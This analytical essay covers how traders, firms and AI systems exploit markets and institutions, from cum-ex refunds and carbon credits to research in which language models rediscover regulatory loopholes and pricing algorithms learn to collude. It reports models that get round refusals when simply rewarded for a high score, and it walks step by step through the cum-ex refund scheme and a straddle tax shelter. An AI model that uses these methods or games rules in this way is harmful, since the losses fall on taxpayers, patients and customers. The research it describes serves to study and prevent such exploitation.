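Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that a trader can be right and still lose everything. Most professional traders manage other people's money, and investors who see a loss can't easily tell a bad bet from a good one that needs more time.

Suppose a fund invests all of its $100 million in an asset that trades at $80 but is worth $100. The price drops to $60, leaving the fund with $75 million. Alarmed investors withdraw $25 million, so the manager has to sell when the asset is cheapest. If the price then rises to $100, the fund ends with about $83 million. It would have had $125 million if nobody had withdrawn.

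Traders who borrow are more likely to run out of money before a sound bet pays off. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included two Nobel laureates, borrowed heavily to bet that gaps between the prices of similar assets would narrow. In 1998 the gaps widened instead, and the fund lost about $4.6 billion in a few months before 14 banks and brokers took it over. Many of the gaps narrowed after the takeover.

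The winners in the four cases were less exposed to this danger. Jane Street's options expired the same day, a lottery draw was over in minutes, and the Bank of England kept the pound fairly stable while Soros built his position. Medallion usually held positions briefly, and its investors were Renaissance employees, who were unlikely to panic. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to do best under these conditions, because the results come quickly. An AI system that planned a five-year bet against an institution would need money that nobody could withdraw in the meantime.

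### When gains stay small

Each extra lottery ticket made the others less valuable, and Medallion's orders moved prices against it. In such cases, a somewhat better strategy earns somewhat more money, unless it also lets a trader act before everyone else. Soros faced no such limit because the Bank of England had promised to buy pounds at a set price. JPMorgan's electricity bidding also relied on payments that the market's rules guaranteed. The silver squeeze of 1980 and the nickel market of 2022 depended more on who controlled the supply.

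A modestly superhuman trading system would therefore probably gain more by finding an institution that keeps such a promise than by forecasting prices slightly better. Such promises are unusual in financial markets but normal elsewhere. A tax credit, for example, usually pays every qualifying company the same rate, however many apply.

We can't tell from these cases how much a slight advantage usually earns, because all four involve people who won. Exchanges and regulators have the records to find out. A researcher would need every order that each firm placed over several years, including firms that failed, along with their borrowing and costs. The researcher could rank the firms by how well their small trades predicted prices, before large orders affected those prices, and then compare the total profits of firms with nearly equal scores. If those profits were also nearly equal, there would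 be little support from markets for the fear that a small edge is enough to earn much more. If the best firm earned several times as much as a close rival, an AI system slightly better than that firm might outearn it by a similar margin.

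## How tax rules, subsidies and drug law were exploited

Agencies that pay a fixed rate to everyone who qualifies ought to be easier to exploit than markets, where rivals who copy a profitable trade usually shrink the profit. Four well-documented cases mostly support this, but in three of them the exploiters needed something newcomers could not easily get, such as an old factory, a drug patent or millions of insured patients.

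### Refunds of tax that nobody had paid

When a Danish company pays a dividend, it withholds 27% for the tax agency. Some foreign shareholders, including American pension plans, can claim that tax back. In "cum-ex" trading (Latin for "with" and "without"), a buyer agrees to buy shares with their dividend but receives them after the dividend has gone to someone else. Suppose a block of shares worth 300 million kroner is about to pay a dividend of 10 million:

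1. The real owner holds the shares on the record date, when the company identifies the shareholders it will pay. The owner receives 7.3 million kroner, and the company sends 2.7 million to the tax agency.
2. Before the dividend, a trader who owns no shares sells a block of the same size to a pension plan for 300 million, for delivery after the record date.
3. After the record date, the trader buys a block for 290 million, because the dividend has gone, and delivers it. The trader also pays the plan 7.3 million to make up for the missing dividend.
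4. The plan's custodian, the firm that holds its shares, issues a document that describes the 7.3 million as a dividend after tax. The plan uses it to claim a refund of 2.7 million.

The trader keeps 2.7 million kroner. The plan has shares and cash worth 297.3 million, so the refund brings it back to the 300 million it paid. The agency has received the tax once, on the real owner's dividend, and refunded it to the plan, which never paid it. The trader and the plan can then share the profit.

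The scheme can work even without the shares. If the plan lends the trader the block it has bought, the trader can use that loan to deliver the block to the plan. The entries cancel out, leaving only the paperwork for a refund.

Many estimates of Germany's losses from cum-ex are around €10 billion. A German law that took effect in 2007 made domestic banks withhold tax on the compensation payment when they acted for the seller. It did not cover foreign banks, so traders used them until a wider reform took effect in 2012. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that cum-ex refund claims were criminal tax evasion. Hanno Berger, a former tax inspector who had become the best-known adviser on these trades, received an eight-year sentence in 2022.

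The largest Danish case concerns Sanjay Shah, a British trader who founded the Solo Capital group in London. The tax agency paid 9.03 billion kroner on 3,399 applications from a network of 190 American pension companies and 24 Malaysian companies, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026). The average refund was about 2.7 million kroner, as in the example above. The agency brought a civil case in London over a larger set of more than 4,000 claims worth 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion). It had paid these claims between mid-2012 and mid-2015, at an average of about 78 million kroner a week.

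The scheme had to pass only simple checks, although Danish prosecutors called it extremely complex. Denmark's national audit office reported in 2016 that the agency had paid refunds without checking that claimants owned the shares or that anyone had withheld the tax. The summary of the London Commercial Court's judgment in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025) describes the controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent".

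Courts have disagreed about whether this was fraud. In December 2024 a Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison, the maximum. It found that his companies had never owned the shares and their documents were fictitious. It also ordered the confiscation of assets worth more than 7 billion kroner, according to Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder jailed over $1.3B tax scam*. Shah maintains that he used a gap in the law. B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026) reports that his appeal opened on 10 November 2026 and that the court plans to give judgment in May 2027. Earlier in 2026, the United Arab Emirates extradited two more traders, who deny defrauding Denmark of over 300 million kroner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Traders Extradited to Denmark in Latest Cum-Ex Crackdown* (2026).

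The civil case in London has gone worse for Denmark. A judge first dismissed it in April 2021, and the agency paid £46 million of its opponents' legal fees, according to *Danish Tax Agency Pays £46 Million Of Legal Costs in U.K. Case* (Hoke, 2021). An appeal revived the case, but after a 138-day trial the same judge ruled against Denmark in October 2025. He found that none of the refund claims was valid under Danish tax law and that Shah had been dishonest in various ways. But the agency had to prove that specific false statements had misled it into paying, and he found that they had not. Denmark's appeal is due in March 2027. Denmark has done better in the United States, where an appeals court upheld a ruling that four investors and their pension plans owe $476 million, according to Law360's *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says*.

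The London judge also concluded that the traders had not set out to trick the agency. They submitted claims and found that the agency paid them. An AI system could probe an agency the same way, filing many small claims and repeating the kind that succeeded, without any plan that a prosecutor could call deceit.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to polluters in rich countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. About a third of the credits went to projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22 (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

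*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (Carbon Market Watch, 2010) put the running cost of burning the gas at about $0.08 per credit, or $940 per tonne of gas. At $10 a credit, each tonne brought in $117,000. The table applies these figures to an invented plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, and leaves out tax and the cost of equipment.

| | Waste at 1.1% of output | Waste at 3% of output |
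|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 made and destroyed | 110 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 1.29 million | 3.51 million |
| Revenue from credits | $12.9 million | $35.1 million |
| Cost of destroying the gas | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |

The plant earns an extra $22 million a year by running less cleanly. The 1.1% is what one factory achieved, and the 3% is the most the rules would credit. At 3%, the credits are worth about $3,500 per tonne of refrigerant. In 2008 the refrigerant sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan a tonne, or about $1,150, so a plant could have profited by making it and throwing it away.

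The officials who designed the scheme had foreseen the problem, so they excluded new factories and capped each plant's refrigerant output and waste rate using its own records from the early 2000s. Many plants then ran almost exactly at their caps. One made 15–20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, when its next crediting year began.

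The best evidence comes from two plants that had periods when they could earn no credits. Both produced much less waste in those periods, including the one that reached 1.1%. Comparing each plant with itself rules out differences in equipment between factories, though two plants are a small sample. The plants ran differently when they could earn credits, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently during emissions tests.

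The caps were also open to manipulation because officials announced the programme in 2003 but based the caps on data that ran through 2004. Managers had time to raise their output or waste before the caps were set, and Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that some did.

Russian factories took part in a separate Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries, under which governments could approve their own projects. A 2015 study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, described in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, found that factories made far more HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent waste gas, once they could earn credits for destroying them. Production of the useful chemicals did not rise to match. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%.

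Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million extra credits. These would have been worth around €600 million at the 2008 price of just over €20, but the price later fell below €1, so the plants probably got much less. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported that three of the four factories had safeguards against inflating waste until 2011, when the projects removed them. The fourth never applied any, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015). Russia had little reason to object, since its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that the country could easily meet its emissions target.

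Munnings and colleagues defend the larger scheme for developing countries. They studied 12 plants in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 and found that emissions cuts that earned no credits probably almost offset the excess credits. Because the caps stayed fixed while the industry grew, plants could not claim credits for some of the gas they destroyed. This conclusion depends on estimates of how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. Even if the excess credits did little net harm to the climate, the plants still had an incentive to make extra waste, and buyers still paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

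The scheme issued 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects between 2006 and 2015. China taxed the revenue from its projects at 65%. The European Union stopped its companies from using these credits after April 2013.

### Delaying cheaper drugs

The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 lets American companies sell generic copies of a drug without repeating its clinical trials. To sell a generic before the drug's patents expire, a company has to challenge the patents that the original maker has listed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the maker sues within 45 days, the FDA generally can't give the generic final approval for 30 months, unless a court rules sooner.

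The maker gets this 30-month delay by filing a lawsuit, before any judge has looked at the patent. The FDA does not check whether a listed patent covers the drug. If a generic would cut the maker's profit by $1 million a day, the delay is worth about $900 million, so a $10 million lawsuit makes sense even if the maker expects to lose.

Companies also found they could get several delays by listing more patents. After the Canadian firm Apotex applied in 1998 to sell a generic version of the antidepressant Paxil, GlaxoSmithKline listed nine more patents. Apotex had to respond to each, and the resulting lawsuits produced five overlapping delays that lasted about 65 months in all. In November 2000, Bristol-Myers Squibb listed a new patent on its anxiety drug BuSpar on the day the old one was due to expire. A December 2003 statute limited brand-name makers to one 30-month delay per generic application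 in most cases.

Makers could also pay their challengers to wait. Suppose a drug earns its maker $500 million a year without competition. If a generic arrives, the maker earns $150 million and the generic company $50 million. Keeping the generic off the market for a year gives the two companies an extra $300 million to share. Any payment between $50 million and $350 million leaves both better off, while patients and insurers pay the higher price.

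The law made such deals more valuable by giving the first generic challenger 180 days without competition from other generics. Before the 2003 statute introduced ways for the challenger to lose that right, a maker that paid it to wait could often hold up all the others. The delay was meant to give courts time to examine patents, and the 180 days were meant to reward companies for challenging weak ones, but together they gave the maker and the challenger a reason to cooperate at the public's expense.

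In June 2013, the Supreme Court decided a case about one of these deals, *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis*. The maker of AndroGel, a testosterone gel, had agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, officially for marketing the drug. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015. The companies argued that the generic would still arrive more than five years before the patent expired. The court ruled that large, unexplained payments can break antitrust law, but it declined to presume that they do and left judges to weigh each deal. The ruling made cash payments riskier, and some brand-name makers offered other benefits instead, such as a promise not to sell their own generic version.

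Drug companies can also limit generic competition without a deal, by making minor changes to a drug. State laws generally let pharmacists replace a branded drug only with a generic of the same form and strength. While Abbott was suing companies that wanted to sell generic capsules of its cholesterol drug TriCor, it introduced tablets in a slightly different strength and stopped selling the capsules. Doctors switched to prescribing the tablets, so pharmacists had few prescriptions they could fill with the generic capsules. Abbott did the same with another new tablet in 2004.

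Two bills would address these practices. The Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act would make payments for delay presumptively illegal, and the Drug Competition Enhancement Act targets reformulations that block generics. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both in April 2025, but they are still pending.

### Diagnoses that raise insurance payments

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, lets members choose a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the plan a set amount for each member, and more for sicker members. It judges how sick they are partly from the diagnoses the plan submits.

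Suppose a plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member, and a record of kidney disease adds $2,400. The plan pays reviewers $50 a member to search old medical files, and they find an unrecorded case in one file in ten. The search brings in an average of $240 a member, even if nobody's treatment changes. It breaks no rule if the patients really have the disease.

Medicare will pay private plans about $76 billion more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in its traditional programme, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, attributes $22 billion to more intensive recording of diagnoses and $57 billion to "favorable selection", meaning that private plans attract people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. These amounts add up to more than $76 billion because the total includes a small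 offsetting item.

The $22 billion is the better measure of exploitation, because favorable selection can happen without anyone planning it. But that figure includes both fraud and honest, more thorough record-keeping, and MedPAC says separating the causes is often impossible.

Medicare corrects only crudely for the extra diagnoses. MedPAC projects that private plans' members will look about 10% sicker on paper than similar people in traditional Medicare. The agency that runs Medicare cuts every plan's scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4% too high on average. It could make a larger cut but never has. A uniform cut also favors the insurers that add the most diagnoses. In 2024, eight insurers recorded their members as more than 20% sicker than similar people in traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra diagnoses raised scores by less than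 the cut.

Insurers' supporters dispute these figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the Medicare agency that put the difference in coding at only 1.5–2%. Insurers also argue that MedPAC ignores the value of what members receive. MedPAC accepts that the extra payments help to fund benefits such as dental and eye care, and that its estimate does not measure insurers' profits. If the lower figure is right, the excess from coding may be roughly half of MedPAC's estimate, but that would still be around $10 billion a year.

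MedPAC's estimate of the total excess fell from 20% of what traditional Medicare would have spent a year ago to 14% now. MedPAC attributes the fall mainly to newer data and a new payment formula that gives less weight to the diagnoses plans recorded most heavily. The plans adjusted the bids they submit to Medicare, and the payments they receive for extra benefits still reached a record high.

### What the exploiters needed

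| | Expertise | Capital | Position | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish refunds | Trading and tax rules in several countries | Modest if the trades cancel out | Pension plans and friendly custodians | About three years |
| HFC-23 credits | Chemical engineering and the crediting rules | About $13.6 million for equipment | A factory old enough to qualify | Seven years or more |
| Drug patents | Patent law and FDA procedure | Money for lawsuits and settlements | An approved drug with patents | Years for each drug |
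| Medicare coding | Medical records and payment rules | An insurer's reserves | Members and access to their files | Continuous |

An AI system would mainly supply expertise. It could read every payment rule, prepare thousands of consistent claims and search medical files for a small fraction of what human reviewers cost. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can already rediscover loopholes that regulators later closed. An AI system could also wait for years, though whoever pays for it might lose interest sooner.

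An AI's expertise would not supply a factory, a patent or a few million insured patients. Companies that already have these could buy the expertise, so AI would probably help existing drug makers and insurers before it helped an outsider. The Danish scheme is the easiest of the four to start from nothing, because setting up small companies and pension plans is mostly paperwork, but someone still had to control the custodians and open the bank accounts.

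Better strategy would probably have added little in Denmark, where almost any well-prepared claim succeeded, or with HFC-23, where the incentive was obvious enough for officials to foresee. A modestly superhuman system would have the most room to improve on human lawyers under Hatch–Waxman, where companies had to combine patent listings, lawsuits, settlements and new formulations while predicting how judges and rivals would respond.

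### Agencies compared with markets

Agencies differ from markets and lotteries in how the gains change as more people exploit them. Danish officials paid the same 27% on every successful claim, while each ticket a syndicate bought in the Massachusetts lottery reduced the other syndicates' winnings. The sums alone do not show that agencies are easier to exploit. The London claims amount to about £9 million a week, while Jane Street earned nearly $40 million a week in India, much of it probably from lawful trading.

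The HFC-23 case falls between the two. The scheme awarded credits at a fixed rate, but factories had to sell them in a market. Their credits added to a glut that helped push the price down, although recession in Europe also cut demand.

Competition among Medicare Advantage plans has not protected Medicare. Insurers attract members by offering extra benefits, so competition pushes them to pass on to members part of what they gain from coding. Insurers project that only about 10% of the payments meant for extra benefits will go to administration and profit. Competition can therefore reduce what each exploiter keeps without reducing the institution's losses. Such an institution looks less exploitable when measured by exploiters' net take than when measured by its losses.

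To compare these institutions fairly, researchers would need to measure losses by random sampling, because famous scandals exaggerate the typical loss. Auditors could check random tax refunds and medical files, and exchanges could supply the trading records of randomly chosen firms. Researchers would then compare the share of money each institution lost and how much the exploiters spent and kept.

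Governments in several countries have moved wind and solar subsidies from fixed rates to auctions, which would allow a more direct test of whether competition reduces exploitation. If audits before and after the change found that ineligible or inflated projects became much less profitable, while eligibility rules and inspections stayed the same, competition would explain the drop. If their profits barely changed, poor checks would more likely be the weakness, and markets with equally poor checks should be just as easy to exploit.

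## What AI systems can already find and exploit

AI systems can already supply some of the expertise that past exploiters needed. Language models have rediscovered loopholes in simulated versions of real rules, and the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. There is less evidence that AI systems make money from real institutions, and some of it comes from companies with a product to sell.

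### Loopholes in simulated rules

A chatbot may refuse a direct request for a legal loophole. Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model would find loopholes when nobody asked for them and training only rewarded good outcomes. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, on matters such as insider trading, bankruptcy and basketball salaries, as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 put the same planted loopholes in invented worlds.

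One of the historical systems covers airline tickets. A traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. The researchers removed ten later amendments, including one against "hidden-city" tickets. A passenger using this method to go from Boston to Chicago might buy a ticket to Denver with a change in Chicago because it costs less than a ticket to Chicago, then skip the second flight.

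Training runs in rounds:

1. A model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a batch of plans. It does not see which actions the simulator recognises or what they lead to.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions, works out the results and awards points.
3. Plans that break a rule or an existing patch get no reward. The others get a reward that depends on their points.
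4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely in future.
5. The researchers' program turns each successful loophole into a patch and adds it to the rules for the next round.

The reward for a valid plan is η + q, where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q ranges from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank in its batch. The reward is 2 for a plan that sets a record and ranks first, and about 1 for a plan in the middle of the batch that sets no record.

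The researchers then compared the plans with the patches they had removed. They counted a patch as rediscovered if at least one plan exploited the gap it had closed. Every method in the table had the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real patches rediscovered | Plans that matched a real patch |
|---|---|---|
| Training on rewards | 61% | 91% |
| Repeated sampling without training | 54% | 84% |
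| Evolving a population of plans | 53% | 79% |
| Prompting again with each new patch | 43% | 79% |

Training helped, but plain repeated sampling found more than half of the loopholes. The sampling result may matter more to an exploiter, because sampling takes no special skill. Four other models, some with only a few billion parameters, rediscovered 46–52% of the patches after the same training.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. A penalty lowers the reward only for plans that trigger it, and many loopholes comply with the rules as written.

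### Discovery or memory

The historical loopholes had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents, so many were probably in the model's training data. One of its airline plans matched nine of the ten missing amendments, but the plan reads like advice from a travel forum. It recommends hidden-city tickets, hand luggage only, booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead and keeping frequent-flyer accounts away from unusual bookings. Its advice to compare fuel surcharges between airlines, which is ordinary shopping, was also counted as exploiting weak auditing of those surcharges.

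In the drug-patent simulation, the model's patches roughly followed the order of the real reforms. The model may have found the most profitable loopholes first, as drug companies had, or it may have drawn on accounts of the reforms in its training data.

The invented worlds are a better test of whether the model was only remembering, because nobody had written about their rules before. Repeated sampling found 61% of the loopholes planted in these worlds, and training found 52%. Memory of particular cases can't explain these results, though the loopholes were of familiar types and human reviewers had checked that each was possible to discover. A model trained only on the historical rules scored more than 15 percentage points higher on the invented worlds than one trained on those worlds. This suggests that the model learned something general about finding loopholes, although the comparison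 uses the best of several saved versions.

Language models also acted as simulator and judge. When people checked 100 of the judge's decisions about whether a plan matched a patch, they agreed with 93. They accepted about 90% of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. These checks show that the scoring was fairly consistent, but the study didn't test any plan on a real airline, court or tax office. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of economic damage.

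The results on safeguards matter more for how people will use such systems. The models often refused when asked directly for weaknesses in a realistic institution, but almost never when the task was to get the highest score. Similarly, a company that wants a tax loophole can just ask for the lowest lawful tax bill. When asked to review its own loopholes, the trained model flagged only 37% as exploitative.

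In five of the historical systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes, including 65 in the airline system, but its airline score never exceeded its first-round level, and its credit-card score peaked almost as early. Patching therefore seems to have removed the most valuable exploits while leaving many less valuable ones. This is encouraging for institutions, but the simulation patches every successful exploit before the next round, which no legislature could do.

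### Tax shelters and lawsuits

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on harder material. They assembled 36 American tax-avoidance strategies in a dataset called Shelter Check. Most came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, which omits the details needed to copy them. An expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing and checking each strategy.

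The researchers gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a strategy that worked in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund that holds a straddle:

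1. The fund sells the losing half at a loss of $10 million, and $9 million of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. Other investors put money into the fund until the taxpayer owns only 10% of it.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning half at a gain of $10 million, and only $1 million of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer can now deduct a net loss of $8 million, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing. Selling both halves in the same year avoids a rule Congress wrote to stop people taking the loss early and the gain later. The other investors receive most of the taxable gain, so the scheme would presumably suit investors who pay little tax.

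Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of this strategy. Private tax advisers keep such plans secret, though, so one of them might already have thought of it. The prompt also removed much of the need to search, because it included only a few relevant provisions from the whole of American tax law.

The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it would certainly fail, then asked newer models whether the altered strategy was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable basis for trying it. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the altered strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The researchers had rewritten the faulty steps until the models stopped calling any of the strategies "correct",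 so the absence of that rating is not evidence of good judgment.

An exploiter using these models would therefore have had to pay someone to check the strategies they produced. If checking a strategy takes nine hours of a lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour, and 11 in 36 strategies work, finding one that works would cost about $29,000 on average, which only a large tax saving would cover.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. So the scores are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do when someone gives them the right provisions.

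A party to a lawsuit can exploit procedure to wear down an opponent. In *LegalSim* (2025), Sanket Badhe had AI agents play plaintiff and defendant in simulated cases, choosing moves such as filing motions and demanding documents, while a program acted as judge. Some agents found sequences of moves that obeyed every procedural rule while driving up the other side's costs or filling its calendar. Such tactics can push an opponent to settle even a weak case. An agent trained by trial and error won more often than a language model choosing its own moves, so a language model may not be the best system for this work.

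### Forecasting

An exploiter also has to predict how people will react. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional human forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average score, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), into a typical case.

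| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The improvement since spring could easily be luck too, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck.

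Only the best bots have caught up with professional forecasters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding forecasts from ordinary bots made the result worse. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest, taking the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately. But they took only six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring. The two groups also worked under slightly different conditions in the spring contest, which Wilson analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and may have had fresher news.

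ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

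This comparison depends on old human forecasts. The institute last questioned superforecasters in 2024 and used statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time and that its results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with beating them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking up data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point is fair. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices instead of making their own forecasts. A copied price can be very accurate, but it is useless to someone who wants to profit by betting against that price.

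Live contests don't depend on the old forecasts or the statistical adjustment. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading Metaculus's summer tournament in August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

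Most of these questions are about what will happen, while a strategist needs to know what will happen after a particular move. A company planning a tax scheme would want to know whether filing 500 claims instead of 50 makes the agency more likely to investigate. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) wrote that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI systems were improving at these questions but were still worse than top superforecasters.

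Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a strategist about the effect of a decision. Companies that file 500 claims may attract more investigations because they are larger. If so, filing fewer claims would not reduce the investigations that their size attracts. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. A strategist can't rerun a real tax year this way, and so has to estimate such effects from messier evidence.

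### Trading profits

If AI forecasters are as good as the best people, some should be making money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described two claims of such profits in July 2026. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to rise and fall with the market. Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events.

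Alexander believed both founders, but neither claim came with audited accounts. Luck could reasonably explain FutureSearch's result, since at least one fund beats the market by 25% in most years, but it is a poor explanation for Preseen's. In a fair game, a gambler's chance of ever multiplying a stake by 57,000 is at most one in 57,000, whatever the betting system. The main doubt is whether Preseen's figures are accurate. If they are, its AI almost certainly had some advantage.

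Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the feat. The AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Like Medallion's, its strategy ran out of profitable bets while it still had plenty of money to invest.

The gains could come from making more bets rather than better ones. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the true chance of winning is 54%. A bettor can put in $2,000 before the price moves, for an expected profit of $160. Someone who needs several hours to research each contract might place ten such bets a week and expect to earn $1,600. An AI system that covers 200 such contracts a week could expect to earn $32,000, even if its forecasts were no better than that person's.

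The public evidence that doesn't depend on founders' accounts is mixed. A Preseen bot beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions, but the contest measured accuracy rather than profit. On ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in public. Two made money and four lost it, with GPT-5 losing more than 60%. That contest lasted only about two weeks and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about how a specialised system would do today.

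Audited financial statements from one AI forecasting company would be inconclusive, because companies that lost money would have no reason to publish theirs. The combined results of every automated account on an exchange would be better evidence.

### Programs that keep prices high

Simple programs can also take money from a market by setting high prices, without forecasting anything. Competition usually keeps prices down because a shop that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on higher prices, but is much harder to apply when their pricing programs reach high prices separately. This is close to a loophole, because the law is meant to protect competition but its wording mostly covers agreements.

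Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two programs in a simulated market and let each learn by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable it expected every price to be in the long run, given the prices both had just charged. It usually chose the best-looking price but sometimes tried another at random. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had chosen:

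new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is how quickly the program learns and δ is the weight it gives future profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

The researchers measured the result on a scale from 0, for the profit of ordinary competition, to 1, for the profit the two would earn if they set prices as a single monopoly:

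Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. If competition would earn each firm $100 a day and monopoly $150, each would earn about $142. The threat of a price war kept prices high, as it does when human managers collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the next few periods.

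The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, in a market that never changed. Adding competitors helped customers, because Δ fell to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

German petrol stations could buy automated pricing software from about 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied its effects in this real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

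The pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits improved demand forecasts alone, which would probably have raised profits for a single adopter too. It doesn't prove that the German programs learned to collude, however, since the researchers had to infer who used them and could not inspect how they worked.

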